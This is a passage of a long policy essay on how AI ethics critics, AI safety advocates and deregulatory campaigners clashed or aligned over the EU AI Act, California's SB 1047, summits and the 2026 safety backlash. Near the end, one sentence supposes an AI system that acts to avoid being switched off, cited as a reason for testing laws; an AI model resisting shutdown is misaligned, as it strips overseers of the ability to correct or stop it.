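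Myers West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussion of the brief had begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The brief was therefore not an attempt to make up for the reply to the pause letter. Myers West also warned that if the law covered only applications, everyone in the supply chain could plausibly deny responsibility.

In a single article, AlgorithmWatch, one of the organisations that signed, called warnings of human extinction baseless and politically motivated and demanded all five of the measures that Gebru and colleagues had proposed. It refused to support the pause letter, partly because, it argued, a six-month break would help the leading companies decide what counts as ethical AI. AlgorithmWatch's rejection of extinction warnings did not depend on thinking that AI was fake, since it also declined to treat language models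 as "gigantic calculators", arguing that playing down what they can do means playing down their risks.

A few days later, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on very powerful general-purpose AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). They were responding to the pause letter and accepted its central message, but distanced themselves from its more alarming claims. The Future of Life Institute had itself been lobbying since 2021 for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. Although the two camps were disparaging each other in the press that spring, in Brussels both were asking for much the same change to the AI Act.

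### The openness statement and the Bletchley summit

On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park, the critics signed a Mozilla statement in favour of open models alongside a very different group of people. Lofgren and Eshoo would later cite this *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* against SB 1047. It conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same of closed ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that a rush toward "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation.

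More than 1,800 people signed. Near the top of the list are several people known for work on present harms:

- Deborah Raji;
- Amba Kak of AI Now;
- Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who was then a Mozilla fellow;
- Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in facial analysis software.

Narayanan also signed, as did LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Andrew Ng, three people from the French AI company Mistral, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. Gebru, Bender and Hanna are not among the first 82 names on the list.

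This is the best evidence for the claim that the critics and the opponents of regulation became unlikely allies. Midha, a partner at a venture capital firm that would fight SB 1047 nine months later, had signed the same text as Kak, the head of AI Now. Its sentence about the wrong kind of regulation was vague enough that Midha could read it as a warning against most regulation and Kak as a warning against rules written by Google and OpenAI. The capture claim had already brought the two camps together. Myers West saw talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room" and so prevent regulation, and Obsolete presents it as somewhat surprising that LeCun and Ng claimed to agree.

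The statement is milder than its list of signatories suggests. It proposes no exemption for open models, names no bill, and makes neither the distraction claim nor the hype claim. It refers to "current and future harms" together. The signatories acknowledged that they held "different, and sometimes divergent" views on how developers should manage and release open models. A critic could consistently sign it and still want strict duties on Meta. But she could not control how legislators used her signature, and Lofgren and Eshoo cited the statement without mentioning that the signatories disagreed.

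Critics also objected to the summit itself. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International and the main American union federation. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity. They said it was being held behind closed doors and focused too much on remote existential risks, when employers were already using AI to help dismiss workers and police were using it to help profile suspects. They wanted affected workers and communities to have a say.

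The union letter made the distraction claim against a government that was not proposing frontier limits. A few days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", even as he spoke of the risk of extinction. The letter could hardly have weakened a binding rule that nobody had proposed, and its signatories wanted more regulation than Sunak did. It may still have contributed to a public impression that concern about catastrophe competed with concern about workers. The guest list gave a different impression, since AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla attended along with the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

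### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

Two weeks later the critics faced a harder test in Brussels, where negotiators from the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states were working on the final text of the AI Act. The version Parliament had adopted in June placed duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), published for these talks, pointed to recent leaps in capability and quoted Yoshua Bengio on how much they had surprised him. The institute works mainly on AI's effects on people and society today, but it was evidently willing to cite a scientist who fears extinction when it wanted a stronger law.

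In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the codes. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, and that Europe needed rules that let its companies compete.

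The governments made the same arguments as industry. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, the two European companies with the best prospects of competing with OpenAI, both lobbied for lighter rules on models. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. The governments did not need the distraction claim, because their case was about competitiveness. On the main legal question, they favoured regulating only the uses of a model and not the model itself, a position that Gebru and colleagues had attacked in April.

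Narayanan and Kapoor are a partial exception, since they too had said that rules should differ between applications. But they said so in a blog post about an American letter, and nothing suggests that the post reached the three governments, which heard the same argument from their own companies' lobbyists.

The signatures on the Mozilla statement are more awkward. Cédric O signed it, as did Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Jean-Noël Barrot, then the French digital minister. Two weeks later Barrot's government was trying to keep binding duties off companies like Mistral. Kak had therefore signed one document demanding such duties and another alongside people working to prevent them. Her positions were consistent, because a person can favour both open models and legal duties on their developers. The demand for binding duties went against Mistral's interests, however, while the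 Mozilla statement suited them, because a reputation for openness was useful to a company asking for exemptions.

The three governments lost on the principle. Under the political agreement of December 2023, which became law in 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model has to:

1. keep technical documentation;
2. give information to firms that build on the model;
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
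4. publish a summary of its training data.

The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The version of SB 1047 that the California State Assembly examined in June 2024 had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high.

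Mistral and its allies still got some concessions. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Disclaimers also still have some effect, because a company that clearly forbids customers from turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to help those who do so anyway. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) had pointed out in April that Gebru and colleagues did not address open-source AI separately, so the lobbyists faced less resistance on that question than they might have.

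The result included measures like those each camp had demanded. The duties on data and documentation resemble what Gebru and colleagues wanted, and the duties on systemic risk are frontier limits that the Future of Life Institute had sought. If the critics' scorn for talk of extinction had seriously damaged the case for frontier limits, Europe in 2023 would have been a likely place to see it, because the scorn was recent, the critics were prominent and powerful governments were looking for reasons to weaken the law.

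### Who took a position on SB 1047

Most of the critics who had campaigned in Brussels were silent on California's SB 1047. No position on the bill is known from AI Now, DAIR, Gebru, Bender, Hanna, Raji or Buolamwini. Neither AI Now nor DAIR appears on the California State Assembly's June 2024 list of declared positions, which includes a Harvard student group among the supporters and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade association, among the opponents.

 

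Groups that work on present harms took positions on SB 1047, and most favoured it. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies, encouraged Californians to telephone their Assembly members and counted dozens of calls. In its statement after the Assembly vote, Accountable Tech (2024) justified the bill mainly by pointing to disinformation and deepfakes. The bill was aimed at catastrophes and dealt with neither, but the group valued it as a way to end the industry's reliance on voluntary promises. The National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that the organization and SAG-AFTRA asked Newsom to sign the bill. The sponsors' list of allies, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, also includes the Latino Community Foundation and several large unions.

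The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy told the Assembly in June that they would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition, which wants companies to disclose their training data, thought the amendments had weakened the bill too much. In *California SB 1047*, he blamed technology lobbyists and said the bill would have little effect on safety.

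Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, were the main opponents with ties to the AI ethics critics. Mozilla (2024) published the letter that the three sent to Wiener on 8 August, the day after Lofgren's first letter, and described the harms the bill targeted as "as of now theoretical". The three praised the plan for public computing power but asked for fundamental changes to the bill. They argued that a developer cannot promise that nobody will misuse an open model, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

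The comparison is poor because anyone can write a ransom note by hand, and the June version of SB 1047 already excluded harms from information that people could get elsewhere. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the April 2023 brief, which staff of Mozilla and Hugging Face had helped to write. Those staff had said in Brussels that developers must not pass all responsibility to the firms that use their models, but their employers said in Sacramento that developers could not reasonably control users. The two positions are compatible if the first covers only flaws in data and design and the second covers only deliberate crimes by strangers. But Mozilla and Hugging Face also had a practical interest in open models, and SB 1047 was the first of the two proposals to threaten them seriously.

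The silence of AI Now and DAIR on SB 1047 is hard to interpret. There is no evidence that the bill's sponsors asked either group for help. Both are small, DAIR is chiefly a research institute, and neither is based in Sacramento. But AI Now had gathered dozens of signatures in support of duties on developers when it cared about a law. SB 1047 also included whistleblower protections, which Gebru and Mitchell had particular reason to like. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) connected these protections with Google's dismissal of the two women.

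The most likely explanation is that a bill about mass-casualty weapons was a low priority for people who thought lawmakers already heard too much about catastrophe. This was a mild form of withholding support, and it probably did the bill little harm, because Newsom already had letters from unions and a national women's organisation, and AI Now's name would have added less than theirs. The critics' silence also left Lofgren and Eshoo free to present Bender's testimony as a case against the bill, and Bender is not known to have publicly corrected them.

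While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Mitchell testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, both of whom worry about catastrophe. Testifying together does not make them allies, but the hearing was about how to oversee AI companies, and all three favoured more oversight. The critics do not all use the same terms, however. In an appendix, Mitchell (2024) called "general purpose" a myth, or a way of being unclear, although Gebru had built a campaign around the term a year earlier.

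### Paris and the attempt to bar state laws

By the time governments met in Paris in February 2025, they had largely moved on from existential risk. The French hosts had put jobs, culture and the public interest on the agenda, and announced a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. More than 100 civil society organisations used the meeting to ask for limits on AI's environmental damage. They wanted data centres to stop relying on fossil fuels, companies to disclose their energy and water use, and local communities to have a say in what gets built.

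In Paris, the critics more or less got the subject they had asked for at Bletchley, but they did not get binding rules. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. If talk of extinction had kept governments from acting on present harms, they should have acted more once the talk died down. They did not do so in Paris, which counts against the claim that such talk was a distraction. It also suggests that the critics gained little from winning the argument over the agenda.

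Three months later, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban would have blocked laws on deepfakes and hiring software, as well as any successor to SB 1047. Kak testified against it at a House hearing the day before the House passed the bill by one vote. The other witnesses came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute and a venture capital firm. This time, R Street, which had signed the coalition letter against SB 1047, was on the opposite side from an AI ethics critic.

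Like Kak, organisations concerned with catastrophe opposed the ban. Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, campaigned against it, as did the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Accountable Tech welcomed the ban's defeat, and in June it had also urged New York's governor to sign the RAISE Act, which would limit frontier AI.

More than 30 California legislators from both parties also joined together to call the ban "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional" in the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the bills on discrimination, led the effort, and Scott Wiener signed. The harms they listed were sexual images of children, deepfake nudes of pupils, chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with minors, and violent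 pornography. Wiener's best-known bill was about catastrophe, but he evidently accepted that present harms made the better argument for this audience.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The critics and the safety groups were only partly responsible. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations and children from online harm, led the amendment to remove it. Opponents of state laws tried again that autumn, but Congress left pre-emption out of its annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

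Groups could oppose pre-emption together without agreeing on which state laws were worth having. Supporting SB 53 required more agreement, because it meant endorsing an actual limit on frontier AI. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups" and Anthropic as supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. This is better evidence of cooperation than the fight over pre-emption, though many of the bill's supporters had also supported SB 1047 and did not need to be reconciled.

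### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports developing it. The preamble mentions lost jobs, civil liberties, dignity and national security before human extinction. That order may have helped to attract an unusually mixed group of signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

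Bender, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and Raji were not among the statement's prominent signatories. Signing a demand to ban superintelligence appears to concede that companies might build it, which is awkward for someone who thinks it is a fantasy. She could still sign on the grounds that banning something impossible would do no harm and might restrain the companies that are trying to build it. But the critics had argued for years that this sort of language advertises AI, so their absence is unsurprising. There is no sign that they campaigned against the statement, and because it was not a bill, their signatures could not have saved it from defeat.

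Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would also pause advanced AI development. Sanders has also campaigned for a halt to new data centres, which environmental groups and many people concerned about present harms also want. It is unclear where AI Now, DAIR and the individual critics stand on the bill, but Sanders's support for both proposals makes it harder to treat the two camps as natural enemies.

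### Openness and the distraction claim

Across these occasions, critics joined industry figures on openness and opposed them on the duties of developers. The record does not show that support for open models turned critics against frontier limits. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed the Mozilla statement, and her organisation was prepared to support an amended SB 1047. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised another letter, in which they urged "great caution" over any rules on publishing open models (Mozilla, 2024). Accountable Tech signed that letter, according to APH Networks' *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*, and was campaigning for SB 1047 five months later.

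Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI were the organisations that signed in support of openness and then opposed SB 1047 as drafted. All three develop or distribute open AI software, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Accountable Tech do not. Five organisations are too few to prove much, but a stake in open models predicts their positions better than their opinions about extinction do.

People who regard catastrophic risks as speculative can nevertheless support openness with far fewer reservations, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Anyone who thinks the next model might help someone make a pathogen has to weigh that danger against the benefits of publication, and may well decide against it. Doubts about catastrophic risk therefore probably made it easier for some critics to sign beside Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, even though the statement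 they signed did not express those doubts.

These signatures gave opponents real but limited help. They put respectable names behind one argument, that rules on frontier models would harm open development, but industry had plenty of technical researchers who made the same argument more directly. The critics' demands for duties on developers ran against industry's interests, and several of those demands became law in Europe. In America, the critics did not put the same effort behind SB 1047, the bill whose supporters most needed to show that it was about more than science fiction.

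## Where deregulatory rhetoric took its arguments from

Opponents of limits on frontier AI say that the danger is hypothetical, that discussing it distracts from more important matters, and that rules against it would protect the largest companies. AI ethics critics have said much the same. In most cases, however, the opponents used these arguments first, so they did not learn them from the critics. They originally used them against targets that included the kind of regulation the critics want.

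### Arguments first made about the internet

*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) made all three arguments about internet policy. Adam Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University that had published his working paper on the subject in February 2012. He defined a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology. Technopanics depend on what he called threat inflation, rhetoric that makes a danger sound much larger than it is.

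Thierer broke a typical appeal to fear into steps: violent video games make children violent, children allowed to play them will commit violent acts later, and therefore we should keep the games away from children. He objected that researchers dispute the link, that a violent child's upbringing or state of mind may be the real cause, that many children play such games without harm, and that parents can screen games without a ban. Similar questions are fair to ask about any proposed law, including one on AI.

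In his version of the hypothetical-risk argument, Thierer attacked the precautionary principle, which he described as a rule that nobody may use an invention until its developers prove it harmless. He thought the rule would stop progress because every technology could pose "some theoretical danger". He also warned that panics draw attention away from much more serious risks, and quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had made a similar point in 2005. For the argument about incumbents, he used "baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Thierer's modern bootleggers included companies that sold age-verification software and lobbied for laws requiring websites to use it.

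Thierer was writing about child safety, privacy and cybersecurity, and did not discuss rogue machines. One of his examples was Gmail, which alarmed privacy advocates in 2004 because Google's software scanned messages to choose advertisements. Some wanted to ban the practice, but by 2012 Gmail had about 425 million users, and Thierer concluded that people had adapted. But Gmail's popularity does not show that the advocates were wrong, and Google stopped scanning messages to personalise advertisements in 2017. In a 2014 book quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Thierer complained about public policy driven by fear of "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". His example was proposed restrictions on the use of personal data.

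Loss of privacy is one of the present harms that AI ethics critics want governments to address. The argument that lawmakers should ignore hypothetical dangers was therefore used against people with similar concerns a decade before anyone used it against SB 1047.

Opponents of environmental rules have also made the distraction argument. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, the precautionary principle diverts limited public health resources from known threats. Its example is Peru, where officials short of money cited a possible cancer risk as a reason to stop chlorinating much of the country's drinking water.

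### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, applied the hypothetical-risk argument to AI in February 2015. He told the news site Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces the interview, which Robohub (2015) linked to on 27 February. Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

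Ng first said this to explain why he had chosen other research. He went further in a Quora answer written while he was still at Baidu (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*), saying that fear of killer AI was already causing policymakers to misallocate resources to "a phantom". He thought job losses were the most important real problem AI would cause. AI ethics critics make nearly the same distraction claim, although they more often mention discrimination or surveillance.

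Ng's remark about Mars depended on the danger being very distant. As evidence, he told Fusion that translation software was far worse than a human translator despite having processed almost every parallel text in English and Chinese. That was a reasonable observation in 2015, but it is a poor guide to the systems of 2026, so people who still repeat the remark need new evidence for it.

The first deregulatory think tank to make clear use of the distraction claim was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington group affiliated with Hodan Omaar's Center for Data Innovation. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who feared an AI apocalypse, naming Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF (2016) argued that they distracted attention from AI's enormous benefits, where an AI ethics critic would have said its harms, and that they might discourage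 investment. The other nominees included states that had limited automatic licence plate readers and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. ITIF therefore saw limits on police surveillance and fears of extinction as examples of the same mistake.

Five months later Kate Crawford, who went on to co-found the AI Now Institute, made the critics' version of the claim in the New York Times. She called worry about an existential threat a distraction from AI systems that were already making inequality worse. Crawford and ITIF both described the worry as "hand-wringing", and so did Vice President JD Vance in Paris in 2025. The shared wording does not prove borrowing, and there is no reason to think that Crawford took the idea from ITIF, a think tank that opposed limits on surveillance.

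### Andreessen's case against regulation

Marc Andreessen made the argument about incumbents well known in the AI debate. A week after the extinction statement, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which used Yandle's comparison in a section on "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The Baptists were sincere believers in the danger, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

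Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists critical of AI hype, made a similar argument in March, about ten weeks before Andreessen. They wrote that the pause letter would help the companies it was meant to regulate. But Andreessen took his terms from an economist's 1983 article, and an investor in start-ups would probably know without reading Narayanan and Kapoor that regulation can protect large firms.

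He also attacked the critics' own concerns. The essay dismisses, in separate sections, the fears that AI will ruin society and take people's jobs, and it lists "AI ethicist" beside "AI safety expert" among the professions that pay people to be doomers. In October 2023 he published a manifesto blaming a long "demoralization campaign" against technology on a list of ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* highlights his claim that impeding AI would cost lives. He evidently did not see tech ethicists as allies against people who worry about extinction.

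Ng adopted the argument about incumbents in the same month. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He opposed licensing but said he supported thoughtful regulation. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023).

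Like Hinton's case, the wider pattern fits the accusation badly. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* finds that most chief executives of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, dismissed or played down the risk of extinction. The warnings came mainly from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms could still gain from rules that shut out smaller competitors.

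### A deregulatory paper that quoted the critics

Thierer did not at first distinguish between AI ethics critics and people worried about existential risk. In his reply to the pause letter, Technology Liberation Front's *On "Pausing" AI* (2023), he described Eliezer Yudkowsky as "a prominent AI ethicist". AI ethics critics would not count Yudkowsky as one of them, because he is among the best-known people who believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

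A year later Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, knew the difference and used it in a paper he wrote with the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, May 2024) quoted Emily Bender's remark that the extinction statement looked like "a media stunt" to draw attention away from actual harms. It also quoted Sayash Kapoor and the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, and cited Timnit Gebru's November 2022 Wired article against effective altruism, a movement that funds much research on existential risk. This documented use is more extensive than Lofgren and Eshoo's footnote citing Bender.

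The critics were most useful to Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors in explaining why a company would frighten its own customers. Thierer had written in 2013 that fear sells, but his examples were firms that sold protection against the danger, such as security consultants. An AI company sells the supposedly dangerous product itself. In their paper, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors argued that fear makes the product look powerful, and they quoted Bender, Brian Merchant and a Google researcher, among others, in support. They also used the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, had introduced in February 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

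The critics also supplied evidence of disagreement. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors wrote that a "major divide" between AI ethics and AI safety would make it harder to agree on global rules, with a footnote to Bender's essay *Talking about a 'Schism' Is Ahistorical*. This is the clearest case of an opponent using the disagreement itself as a reason to delay.

They told policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones", which sounds like the critics' own demand. But they were also unhappy that Italy banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy. They were unhappy too with Senator Josh Hawley's proposals for licences and lawsuits, which he justified partly as protecting privacy and children. Their recommendations left out the critics' proposals for binding rules.

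The borrowing sometimes went the other way. In July 2023 AlgorithmWatch, which had signed the call to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI, published a chart of people it accused of spreading panic about AI. It credited Weiss-Blatt, who had made a similar chart, as the inspiration.

Thierer and his colleagues at R Street had quotations from several critics ready before the campaign against SB 1047 peaked, but the coalition letter that R Street signed that August contained none of them. Their absence is fairly good evidence that the organisations did not think quoting an ethics scholar would impress Governor Newsom, though R Street was only one of eight signatories and may not have chosen the citations.

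| Argument | Use before the AI debate | Early use about AI by industry or its allies | Early use about AI by a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is hypothetical | Thierer, 2012, on the internet | Ng, February 2015 | Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2023 |
| It distracts from what matters | Sunstein, 2005; Thierer, 2012 | ITIF, January 2016 | Crawford, June 2016 |
| Rules would protect incumbents | Yandle, 1983; Thierer, 2012 | Andreessen, June 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2023 |
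| Fear helps to sell the product | Thierer, 2012, on security firms | Weiss-Blatt, April 2023 | Vinsel, February 2021, on technology in general |

Earlier examples may exist on both sides, but the dates make it very unlikely that opponents needed the critics' help to think of the first three arguments. They are more likely to have learned from critics that fear can advertise AI. An old argument can also become more persuasive when someone without a financial interest repeats it, as Baum had predicted, but dates of first use don't show whether this happened.

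### The arguments in the White House

Vance used two of these arguments at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He then warned that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents. When a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the regulation would serve the public or the company. AI Now could have endorsed that question, but it would have answered with stricter rules for large companies, whereas Vance was asking European governments to relax theirs.

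David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said that one leading model was supposed to improve itself and leave its competitors far behind, but several companies' models were performing at about the same level. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, said in August that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved, though AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that verdict look premature.

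None of these statements mentions an AI ethics scholar. A more obvious source for Sacks and Krishnan is venture capital, where both had worked. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz when its co-founder published his essay about bootleggers. Krishnan's complaint about distraction also differed from that of AI ethics critics. They think that talk of superintelligence keeps governments from regulating, while he complained that it had encouraged harmful policy.

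### The backlash of September 2026

The same arguments returned a year later, when the warnings had become much harder to ignore. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of Twitter posts. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three weeks the posts had 173 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on developers to pace their work on the most advanced models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

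Conservatives voiced doubts almost at once. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection on 10 September, Stauffer (2026) pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". In a post on 19 September, he promised not to hinder the industry and said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with anything bad.

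For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 Twitter posts through keyword searches, with help from AI tools. He identified dozens of accounts promoting hostility to AI safety and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack predated Coxon's resignation but surged immediately after it.

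Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it. He names Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-backed political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future, and the All-In podcast. Some prolific posters had no known ties to industry. A few, such as the commentator Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

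This result has several limitations. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety commitments, so he has a side in the dispute. He chose accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his collection cannot show how common left-wing scepticism was. He also concentrated on Twitter, which many left-wing academics have left. Keyword searches miss people who use other words, and AI tools can misread sarcasm. Finally, posts would suddenly increase after a major news story whether people were coordinating or were angry and acting separately. The ties he documents make coordination plausible, but the timing adds little evidence for it.

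His evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that the most active accounts belonged to people with their own reasons to oppose regulation and that the lines of attack he describes were mostly unlike anything an AI ethics critic would say. The attack on effective altruism is a partial exception. Gebru had criticised the movement in 2022, and Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors cited her article two years later, so some of the movement's opponents on the right could have read her. But its reputation had suffered far more from one of its largest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month Gebru's article appeared.

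One article from these weeks, Lind's (2026) *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, did directly use a progressive's words. Lind argued that existing laws, with some modifications, could deal with AI, and that both self-regulation and a comprehensive new AI law would be mistakes. He presented Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as having reached similar conclusions. Khan had written that discussion of new legal regimes should not "distract" from the fact that existing laws already apply to AI, but also that government "can and must" pursue new efforts at the same time. Lind quoted both statements, though the second contradicts his suggestion that she considered existing law sufficient. Khan is a competition lawyer, not an AI ethics scholar, but Lind's use of her words shows how easily a demand for enforcement can serve as an argument against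 legislation.

### What the critics wrote in the same weeks

Three essays by left-leaning sceptics show how much the critics and the opponents of regulation had in common that autumn. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour says that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's importance to investors and distract from the damage it is already doing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect), the science writer Philip Ball says that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and he cites Bender on how the news was constructing expertise. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, wrote *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) two days after Coxon resigned. He thinks the warnings create another cycle of marketing hype.

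Much of this would have suited the accounts that Johnston studied. Karpf calls rationalism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, "essentially a cult", and those accounts said almost the same of effective altruism. All three writers agree with conservative commentators that the public should not simply trust Coxon. But Seymour and Karpf accept that people like him believe what they say, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of a publicity stunt or a paid influence campaign.

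Opponents of frontier limits could use Seymour's technical argument most directly. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that training only reduces the gap between its predictions and the correct answers. He concludes that stories about machines pursuing hidden aims mistake a pattern in the model's behaviour for a cause of that behaviour. Like Bender's account of how language models work, this is a poor reason to reject a law that requires developers to test what their models can do. A system that reliably behaved as if it wanted to avoid being switched off would be dangerous even if it had no internal goals.

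The essayists differ most from the deregulators in what they want to happen to the industry. Seymour wants attention to return to the harm AI companies cause. Ball wants the public to stop letting those companies set the terms of debate. Karpf, who has the most definite plan, wants to slow the industry by fighting data centre construction and to weaken its leaders' power after the investment bubble bursts. He would strongly support robust regulation if Kamala Harris were president. Trump and the venture capitalists who opposed regulation wanted AI companies to build faster.

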